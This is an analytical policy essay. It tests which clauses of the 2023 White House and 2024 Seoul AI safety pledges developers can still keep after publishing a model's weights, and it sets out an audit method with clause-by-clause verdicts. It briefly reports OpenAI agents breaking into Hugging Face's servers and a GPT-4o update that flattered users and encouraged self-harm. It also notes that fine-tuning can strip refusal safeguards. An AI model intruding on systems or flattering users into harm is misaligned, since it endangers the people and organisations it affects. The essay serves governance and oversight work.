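# Which AI safety pledges can be kept once a model's weights are published

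## Open-weight models and the pledges their developers have signed

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Many of the companies that publish weights have also signed safety pledges, the best known at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some clauses in those pledges depend on the developer still running the model, so a company that has published the weights may be unable to fulfill those clauses.

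"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release open while holding back the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires. The missing data matters little for safety pledges, because the weights alone are enough to copy, run and retrain a model.

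### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs only on servers that belong to the developer or its partners. A prompt typed into Claude goes over the internet to one of these servers, usually from an account that the company can identify. Classifiers, separate programs trained to spot dangerous material, can check the prompt before the model processes it and the answer before it goes back. The company can keep a log, suspend the account, replace the model with a corrected version for every user at once, or switch it off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that people had used the model "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, all of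 which required being able to see the traffic.

To run a model themselves, users download the weight files from a site such as Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, and load them onto hardware of their choice. For the largest models, that hardware is expensive but no longer unusual. Meta's Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights), and according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* it runs on two Apple desktop computers. Prompts can stay on the user's machines, and no classifier inspects them unless the user installs one. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the downloaded weights retain that training, but the user can often remove it with further training. If the developer finds a fault and publishes a better version, users who prefer the old one can keep using it.

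In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

Many people use open-weight models through a third party that runs the weights for them. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) names Baseten, Groq and Together AI among the firms that serve Muse Spark. These firms can see and filter prompts and drop customers. Meta can't do any of this unless the firm gives it access.

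Some developers publish a model's weights and also run the model as a hosted service. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral AI put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face at the end of October 2026. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company warned that the safeguards on its own servers do not carry over to copies that others host, and that teams who run the model themselves must build their own. Mistral could therefore keep a promise to monitor use on its own service, but would have no way to keep it for downloaded copies.

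A company that hosts a model can monitor its use but may choose not to. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Amazon serves its open-weight model Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud platform, with what it calls zero data retention, meaning it stores neither prompts nor outputs. An auditor therefore has to check both what monitoring the developer could do on a hosted model and what it actually does. For downloaded copies, the auditor only has to check what the developer could do, and it usually can't monitor them at all.

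### Claimed benefits

Many arguments for publishing weights rest on this same loss of control. Users can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own task and pay only for computing power. AISI adds that no provider can change or retire the model they build on, though this also means that the developer cannot fix a criminal's copy. Open models tend to be cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that tasks both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, points to farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Some safety research also requires the weights themselves. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights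 and argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. CBS News reported that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers and guardrails on closed models blocked its reverse engineering of the attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the further claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The economic benefits are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specifically of open-weight models and had to infer from work on open science and open-source software.

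### Distance from the frontier

A developer's inability to keep a pledge matters more if its model is more capable. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months, according to estimates collected in *Open-weight models* by the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Eight points is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was around three months, so the gap was not closing on this measure. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch found a longer lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model.

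In AISI's own tests of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks ranging from beginner to expert level. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. It treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

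Early evidence on that came within weeks, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a benchmark of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 still completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so this is evidence only about small and poorly protected systems.

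Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the test used. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. AISI found that V4 Pro matched a closed model only five months older on short cyber tasks. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for late 2026, though the gap may be larger on tasks that no public benchmark covers.

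Small models have also improved. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta scored 15% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems in 2023, and an IBM Granite model of nearly the same size scored 93% in 2026. That benchmark is now too easy to distinguish between good models, but the comparison gives an idea of what a modest computer can run.

### The pledges

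The Biden administration obtained the first set of pledges in July 2023 from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out the pledges as eight voluntary commitments, from testing models before release to watermarking generated images. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

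The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen initial signatories. They included all seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Cohere and IBM from the September group. The new signatories were Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). These commitments are also voluntary. They repeat most of the White House commitments and add a procedure for setting risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would consider a model unacceptable without further safeguards.

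Signatories in Seoul also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The developer writes its own framework, decides which models it covers and can revise it, though under the Seoul text it should explain changes publicly. In early 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included eleven published frameworks. Seven signatories had none at that point: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Open weights are a central part of the business for two of these late signatories, Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead of writing a framework, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on devices.

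Both government-brokered texts define the models they cover by comparison with the best ones, which is awkward for open releases that trail them. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples to surpass. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers most of the large open-weight language models of recent years. Epoch AI's index scores the original GPT-4 at 126, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 141 and Z.ai's GLM-5 at 147. If the frontier moves with every new release, the pledge never covers an open model that is four months behind. The named examples favour the fixed date, but the wording permits both readings.

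The Seoul text has no such examples. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a signatory could argue that it excludes a release that trails by a few months. That reading would have a strange result for Muse Spark. Meta first offered it as a hosted model in April 2026, when it scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch's index. Meta released the open-weight version in October, after rivals had released stronger closed models. Read literally, the pledge would have applied while Meta could still switch the model off, but no longer applied by the time the weights were published. Meta does not seem to have interpreted the pledge this way. Mint reported that, according to Meta, the open version had passed release criteria derived from the company's own framework and had received extra safety training because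 others can modify it.

A pledge's drafters can also explicitly exclude open models. The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a newer voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but does not cover open ones.

### Signatories that have published weights

At least ten of the twenty Seoul signatories have released open-weight models since they signed. Seven of them, with a recent example each:

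| Developer | Pledges signed | Open-weight model | Released | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | White House, Seoul | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Business Standard |
| Google | White House, Seoul | Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| IBM | White House, Seoul | Granite 8B | May 2026 | RedMonk |
| Meta | White House, Seoul | Muse Spark, open-weight version | 15 October 2026 | CNA |
| Mistral AI | Seoul | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Stanciuc |
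| OpenAI | White House, Seoul | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai (as Zhipu.ai) | Seoul | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI |

The other three are Microsoft, with Phi-4 (weights published in January 2025); Cohere, with Command A (March 2025); and the Technology Innovation Institute, with Falcon 3 (December 2024).

OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their strongest ones hosted, so a clause that assumes the developer controls the model fits most of what they sell. It doesn't fit the flagship models of Mistral and Z.ai, which are open-weight. Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights closed, signed the same Seoul wording as Mistral and Z.ai. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open-weight models rank among the strongest, signed neither text.

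## How to test a pledge clause against an open release

When a pledge's signatories release their models in different ways, an auditor can't tell from the text alone which duties each signatory can perform. The auditor has to separate the duties and compare each one with the way a particular model reaches its users. The closest published precedent is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It goes through an earlier risk framework for AI developers, flags the steps that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and proposes substitutes. The same approach works for pledges, although their wording is often vaguer.

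### Splitting the text into single duties

One sentence in a pledge can contain several duties, and an open releaser may be able to keep only some of them. Policy researchers split rules into parts with a method called Institutional Grammar. Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, divide a rule into the actor, the action, the action's target, the context, how strongly the rule binds, and the penalty for breaking it. Context includes when the rule applies and how the actor must carry it out. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this work, uses the rule that drivers must stop at the line when the light is red, where the red light is the "when" and the line is the "how". A good place to stop splitting is when each statement is what Frantz and Siddiki call atomic, meaning that none of its parts combines two things, such as two actors or two actions.

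Pledges need only a reduced version of this, with five parts: who must act, what they must do, to which model, when, and to what standard. It leaves out the penalty because voluntary pledges have none. *Governance in Practice* (2026) made a similar reduction for the governance documents of open-source software projects. Where a pledge omits one of the five parts, the auditor should write down what they assumed.

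*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. The pledge to carry out internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, has a separate indicator for each kind. Amazon got the point for internal red-teaming but not for external, and Cohere got the reverse, a difference that a single score for the pledge would have hidden.

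Splitting doesn't remove all ambiguity. Two of the researchers independently scored 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. It's worth having two people sort a pledge separately and list the clauses they disagree on, since those probably need redrafting.

### Four questions about each duty

The auditor first asks whether the developer has to do anything after publishing the weights. A duty to test a model before release ends while the developer still has full control, but a duty to monitor or repair it continues afterwards. In a staged release, the auditor's verdict needs a date, because a developer may be able to keep a pledge at one stage and not at the next. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered it through an API (an interface that lets other software send prompts to a hosted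 model), and published the weights last. Z.ai could have banned abusive users throughout the API stage, but it could not ban people who later downloaded the model.

The next question is what the developer must control in order to perform the duty. The examples here are invented.

| What the duty requires | Example | Who can do it for a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the copies | Replace a faulty version everywhere | Whoever holds each copy |
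| Control of the computation | Filter or log prompts | Whoever runs the model, either the user or a third-party host |
| Control of the users | Ban a customer | A third-party host, for its own customers |
| Only information | Publish test results | The developer |

Clauses that only require a developer to report information are the easiest to keep after an open release, provided the developer can get the information. It can publish its own test results, but it can't report how many people misuse downloaded copies. At best it has indirect signals, such as modified versions that people post publicly.

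Third, does the clause promise a result or an effort? "We will prevent" promises a result. The White House signatories promised only effort when they agreed to "work toward" sharing information, and a developer can nearly always make some effort. On the vaguest clauses, Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even if the companies also did things that worked against the commitment, and they came to doubt that such broad commitments mean much. Effort wording doesn't make every clause possible to keep, though. A developer can't keep a promise to make its best efforts to switch off downloaded copies, because it has no way to even attempt it.

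Finally, the auditor checks whether the scope words exclude released models. Phrases such as "on our platform" leave out downloaded copies. Comparisons with other models can have the same effect. The July 2023 White House text covered models more powerful than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues report that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Auditors need to check which version they are reading, because an open model that trails its rivals but is the best its developer has made could fall outside the July wording and inside the September wording.

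### The four verdicts

A clause *can be kept* if the developer can do what it requires, to the stated standard, for every copy the clause covers, while the weights remain public. For example, a developer can keep a pledge to publish the results of pre-release tests.

A clause *can be kept in a weaker form* if the developer can't do what the clause says but can take a lesser step that serves the same purpose. A developer can't install a security fix on every downloaded copy, but it can publish and announce the fix. The auditor should name the lesser step and not count it as meeting the clause as signed.

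*Empty compliance* means the developer meets the clause only because the release has removed what the clause applied to. Suppose a company promises to review every flagged conversation on its service each week, then closes the service and offers the model only as a download. The company still meets the clause because it has no conversations to review, but people can continue to misuse the model where the company can't see them.

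Wang and colleagues found a related problem with the White House pledge on watermarking audio and images. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, but only eight made models that produce audio or images. Many of the others met the pledge "vacuously", in the researchers' word, because they had nothing to watermark. In empty compliance, by contrast, the release removes what the clause applied to, but a table of scores would show both cases as successes.

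A clause *cannot be kept* if nothing the developer could do after release would meet it or usefully advance its purpose. Clauses that promise a result and require control of copies, computation or users usually get this verdict. Before reaching it, the auditor should check whether the developer could do something less that would justify the weaker-form verdict.

### An invented clause, step by step

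Take this invented clause: "We will suspend access within 24 hours of confirming serious misuse."

The clause requires the developer to suspend access within 24 hours of confirming serious misuse, but it doesn't specify whether that means the misuser's access or everyone's. It doesn't name a model, so it presumably covers all the developer's models, including those with published weights. The developer keeps the pledge only if access actually ends. The clause doesn't define "serious" or "confirming".

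The developer would have to perform this duty after release, which would require controlling the users or the computation. In the clause, the developer promises a result, and the wording does not exclude released models.

A developer that hosts its model can keep the clause whether "access" means one account's access or everyone's. Blocking one account is routine, and Anthropic took the more drastic step of cutting everyone off in June 2026. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the US Commerce Department told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. It did this because of export law, not misuse, but it would need the same power to carry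 out the invented clause.

For a developer that also publishes its weights, the answer depends on how the misuser reaches the model.

| Where the misuser runs the model | What the developer can do within 24 hours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Block the account or switch off the model | Can be kept |
| A third-party host | Ask the host to drop the customer | Can be kept in a weaker form |
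| The misuser's own hardware | Take down its download page, which leaves the misuser's copy running | Cannot be kept |

A contract that obliges the third-party host to act on the developer's request would change the second row's verdict to "can be kept". The clause isn't limited to any one of these routes, so overall it cannot be kept for an open release.

The word "confirming" causes a further problem. The developer can't see how downloaded copies are used, so it will seldom confirm misuse unless a victim, a journalist or the police bring it evidence. Until then, it keeps the pledge only because the release left it unable to confirm misuse itself, which is empty compliance. Once the evidence arrives, the 24-hour deadline starts and the developer has no way to meet it. Changing the clause to "suspend access to our services" wouldn't help a company that offers only downloads, because it has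 no services to suspend.

### Structural inability and other reasons for failure

A developer may fail to keep a clause because it doesn't want to, can't afford to or lacks a technique that works. Structural inability is different because it follows from the release itself. To check for it, the auditor can ask whether more will, money or research would let the developer keep the clause while the weights stayed free to download.

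Amazon could store the prompts sent to Ergo on its own cloud platform, because it runs the servers, but it chooses not to. A small company that hosts a popular model but can't pay enough people to review suspicious accounts is limited by cost instead.

Techniques for making safeguards survive fine-tuning (further training on new data) are immature. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. Better research might let a developer promise that its safeguards will withstand a stated amount of fine-tuning, but it is much less likely to support a promise that nobody can ever remove them.

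The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says there is no way to roll back all existing copies of an open-weight model or to ensure that they all receive safety updates. A larger budget wouldn't let the developer replace a faulty version on every downloaded copy, because the developer doesn't have access to the computers that hold the copies.

### The argument for structural inability

The argument has five premises:

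1. Some clauses require the developer, after release, to observe, change or stop the model while other people are using it, or to shut some people out.
2. To do this, the developer needs control over the copy in use, the computer running it or the user's access to them.
3. Once the weights are public, people can run a complete copy on computers that the developer doesn't control, without contacting it.
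4. Nothing inside the weights or supplied with them gives the developer reliable control over such a copy.
5. The developer can't get the copies back.

It follows that no amount of will, money or skill will let the developer perform these duties for those copies.

Licences do not undermine the second premise, because they give a developer no power to stop someone within 24 hours. The developer can forbid certain uses and sue people who break the terms, but it must first find them, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that terms of use can be difficult to enforce. If the developer does sue, a court might eventually order the person to stop.

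The third premise is close to the definition of an open-weight release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access with a break where the weights become public, after which the developer no longer has a host's controls. Hardware costs limit who can run the largest models, but they give the developer no control over anyone who can pay. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more.

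The fourth premise is the most likely to change with new technology. At present, users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues say that thousands of open-weight text models exist that were fine-tuned specifically to disable them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* discusses encrypted weights and keys managed in the processor, which could prevent a model from running without authorisation. It calls these ideas promising but says nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier-scale model. If they did work and the developer held the keys, the third premise would fail too, because people could no longer run the model without the developer. The release would then be more like a hosted model than an open-weight one.

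For the fifth premise, Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared. OpenAI had the same skill and resources in both cases, so the difference came from how it released the models.

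### Two objections

Someone could object that publishing the weights may itself breach a pledge to suspend access, because the developer chose to give up that ability when it could have kept the model hosted. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists hosted access, selected pre-release and no weight release among a laboratory's options, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a company whose business depends on open weights can use some of them.

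The objection is right about responsibility. Someone who promises to return a borrowed car and then sells it can't return it, but has still broken the promise. Likewise, "cannot be kept" describes what the developer can do now and doesn't excuse the developer. Whether the release was a breach depends on what the pledge covered at the time. The case for a breach is strong if a company promised to suspend misusers of a hosted model and then published that model's weights while the promise was in force. It's weaker if the company was already known for open releases when it signed and the text didn't mention them. Reading the clause as a hidden ban on the company's main business would then be implausible, and the drafters more likely had only hosted models in mind.

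An auditor should record separately whether the developer can perform the duty in a pledge clause and whether that duty bound the developer when it published the weights. The test is best run before publication, because the developer can't make the model closed again afterwards.

Another objection is that developers who host their models don't have full control either. Thieves can steal weights, customers can misuse fine-tuning services, and some customers run closed models on their own machines. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments on removing safeguards used developers' own fine-tuning services. Solaiman and colleagues say that open and closed release may both fail to fully address misuse.

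These cases differ in how much control the developer has lost. If its weights are stolen, the developer has no more control over the thief's copy than it would after an open release, but it can still suspend all its customers. With a fine-tuning service, the developer runs the computation, so it can inspect the training data and delete the resulting model. If it misses misuse at first, it can still act once it finds out. A copy on a customer's own machines is closer to an open release. The developer knows who has the copy and has a contract with them, but it may not see the prompts, so it might be able to keep only a weaker duty to monitor.

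The objection shows that auditors should sort by copy and route of access instead of labelling whole companies open or closed, but the two kinds of release still differ. A hosted developer loses control of particular copies when something goes wrong or when it makes an exception for a customer, whereas an open releaser gives up control of every downloaded copy as a normal part of release. The open releaser can learn that someone is misusing one of those copies and still have no means to stop it.

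### Common sorting errors

Unless a pledge defines "deploy" more narrowly, the auditor should assume that it includes publishing weights. Casper and colleagues use "deployment" for open-weight releases too. Solaiman and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that defines release as making parts of a model available and treats deployment as the point where it affects people. A company could use that distinction to argue that it hasn't broken a pledge not to deploy a dangerous model if it only published the weights. But the pledge would then forbid a hosted service that the company could switch off while permitting a download that it couldn't recall, which can't be its purpose.

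"Deploy" also needs care because a promise not to start deploying differs from a promise to stop. Any developer can keep a promise not to publish a model. Once it has published the weights, a promise to stop deploying can only mean that it will stop distributing them itself, which leaves existing copies in use.

Auditors can also mistake control of the developer's own hosted copy for control of all copies. Mistral can block an account on its service, but this doesn't affect someone who downloaded Large 4. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a download removes each of a host's powers "with respect to that copy". A developer that also runs a hosted service keeps those powers over its hosted copy and should get credit for using them.

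Scoring whole companies makes this mistake easier to make. When an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship, though they acknowledged that the pledge might cover other models. This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing sixteen companies. But OpenAI's flagship is hosted, so a score based on it doesn't show whether OpenAI can keep the same clause for gpt-oss-120b.

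## The Seoul and White House commitments, clause by clause

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep most of what companies promised at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, because most of the clauses concern testing, reporting and research. The clearest exception is paragraph V of the Seoul text, which commits developers to keep finding further safeguards so that a model's risks stay below its thresholds. The verdicts below assume that the model is within the pledge's scope, which covers either most large open-weight models or almost none, depending on how one reads a few words in each text.

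### The White House commitments of 2023

The July and September signatories took on the same eight duties. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), differs in scope and adds a few qualifications. For example, its signatories have to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This barely narrows the duty for a developer that publishes its model's weights, since it can't know what people will use the model for. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

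| No. | Duty | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team each major new release, with help from independent experts | Can be kept | The developer tests before it publishes |
| 2 | Work toward sharing information on risks and on attempts to get round safeguards | Can be kept | It requires only information, though an open releaser sees fewer of the attempts |
| 3 | Protect proprietary and unreleased weights from thieves and insiders | Can be kept until publication | Published weights are no longer unreleased, so the duty ends |
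| 4 | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Can be kept | The duty is to encourage reports, not to repair every copy |
| 5 | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and offer a tool that recognises them | Can be kept in a weaker form | People who run the weights themselves can leave out or remove the mark |
| 6 | Report each significant release's capabilities, limits, test results and suitable uses | Can be kept | It requires only information |
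| 7 | Research societal risks, protect privacy and children, empower safety teams | Can be kept | The wording is general and asks for effort |
| 8 | Develop AI for problems such as disease and climate change, and support education | Can be kept | Open models can serve the same ends |

Commitment 1 is easy to keep partly because it does not cover the release decision. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how test results would affect deployment, or how they would decide whether to publish weights. A company could therefore find a serious danger in testing, report it under commitment 6 and publish the weights without breaking either commitment. If it had kept the model hosted instead, it could still act on the finding later.

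Commitment 3 covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". A release the company chooses to make is sanctioned, so publishing a model's weights ends this duty for that model without breaching it. The government's fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), supports this reading because it records the companies' agreement that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". An open releaser should therefore be able to show that it considered those risks before publishing, although neither document sets a standard for doing so.

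After publishing a model's weights, a company could truthfully report that nobody has stolen them. An auditor should not count this as meaningful compliance, because the weights are already public. The commitment to protect weights still matters for those the company hasn't published, such as the weights of a larger hosted model or of the open model before its safety training.

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies, and the average for commitment 3 was 17%, the lowest of any commitment. Eleven companies got zero, including IBM, Meta and Nvidia. The researchers used only what companies had disclosed, so a zero means a lack of public evidence, not necessarily poor security. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret because they judged it on Llama, an open-weight model. The researchers recommended tailoring commitments to each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask for weight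 security from a company that develops few models. The same argument supports a separate version of this clause for companies that release weights openly.

Under commitment 4, companies set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or add AI to their existing bug bounty programmes. An open releaser can do this as well as anyone, and outsiders may find more flaws when they can examine the weights. According to the fact sheet, reporting allows flaws to be "found and fixed quickly", but the commitment doesn't require companies to fix them. Suppose Z.ai paid for a report of a prompt that defeats GLM-5.2's refusals and then published a corrected version. Copies already downloaded would keep the flaw, and anyone who read the report could exploit it. A developer that hosts its model can avoid this by fixing the flaw before announcing it. An open releaser can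 still keep the commitment, but doing so improves safety less. Open release doesn't explain why eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this commitment.

Commitment 5 covers audio and images but not text. A company that publishes an image generator can include marking software with the weights and mark everything its own service produces. But it can't promise that marks on images from other people's copies will be robust, as the commitment requires.

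Commitment 7 is vaguely worded, but its promise to empower trust and safety teams could depend on control of the model. Wang and colleagues credited only Google and Inflection with empowering these teams, because their teams took part in decisions before launch and could use a full range of tools to block malicious actors. An open releaser can let its team delay a launch, but the team can't block someone who has already downloaded the model. If a future pledge adopted the researchers' stricter standard, an open releaser could keep this part only in a weaker form.

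### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The opening paragraph of AGORA's copy of the Seoul text contains the signatories' promise to publish a safety framework. It also lists eight best practices that closely match the White House commitments. Paragraphs I to VIII set out how the signatories will manage severe risks. Several paragraphs combine duties that need to be judged separately.

| Paragraph | Duty | Verdict | Reason |
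|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework | Can be kept | Any developer can write one |
| Opening | Follow eight current best practices | As for the matching White House commitments | The duties are nearly the same |
| I | Assess risks throughout the model's life, including before deployment | Can be kept | The developer can test its own copy at any time |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Can be kept | The developer does this on paper |
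| II | Check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close | Can be kept for capability thresholds | Retesting the weights provides the answer |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Can be kept | The duty is to explain, though the plan has to suit an open release |
| IV | Develop and deploy only if remaining risks would stay below the thresholds | Can be kept | It binds the decision to release |
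| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Can be kept | It asks for effort |
| V | Find further mitigations as needed to ensure that risks stay below the thresholds | Cannot be kept for downloaded copies | New safeguards don't reach them |
| VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V | Cannot be kept in full | It includes the failing part of V |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Can be kept | It concerns the company's own organisation |
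| VII | Be transparent about implementation, and share sensitive details with trusted actors | Can be kept | It requires only information |
| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | Can be kept | "If at all" means that even "they don't" is an acceptable answer |

Some signatories failed to keep commitments that any developer could keep. In late 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Zhipu, now Z.ai, has since co-written a risk framework for open-weight models, so publishing weights evidently did not prevent it from writing one.

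A risk assessment under paragraph I should consider how well the developer's mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can foresee that some users will remove its refusal training, since people have already done this to thousands of models. An assessment that assumes the model will keep refusing therefore falls short of paragraph I, however many tests the developer ran.

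Paragraph II includes "monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". The developer can do this with its own copy of the weights, without watching users. It can repeat its tests when researchers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, and it can fine-tune the copy to see what a determined user could achieve.

Whether retesting is enough depends on how the developer has defined the threshold. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment contexts, as long as a breach can be assessed. The developer can measure a capability threshold such as "the model can take over a defended corporate network unaided". A threshold based on how many criminals use the model would be a poor choice, because a developer that has published the weights doesn't have that information.

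The harder problem is responding when a retest shows that a published model has crossed the threshold. A developer that has released the weights fulfils its duty to monitor by discovering the breach, but it can't add filters as a host could. It can warn governments and likely victims, and paragraph VII already provides for sharing sensitive details with trusted actors.

Paragraph III requires developers to "articulate" how they will identify and implement mitigations, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. When a developer plans to publish its weights, a credible plan has to rely mainly on what the developer does before publication. If it copies a plan written for a hosted model, with filters and account bans, it will be describing mitigations it can't implement.

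An open releaser has the most control over whether it keeps paragraph IV. Signatories set out what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold and commit in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's press release from the Seoul summit summarised this as a promise not to do either if companies can't sufficiently mitigate the risks. A developer can always keep that promise by not publishing the weights.

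Paragraph IV can still be stricter for a developer that publishes its weights than for one that hosts its model. A host can count its filters, its account checks and its ability to switch the model off when it estimates the residual risk. None of these protects anyone from a downloaded copy. The same model might therefore be below the threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download, and paragraph IV would then permit the service but forbid publishing the weights.

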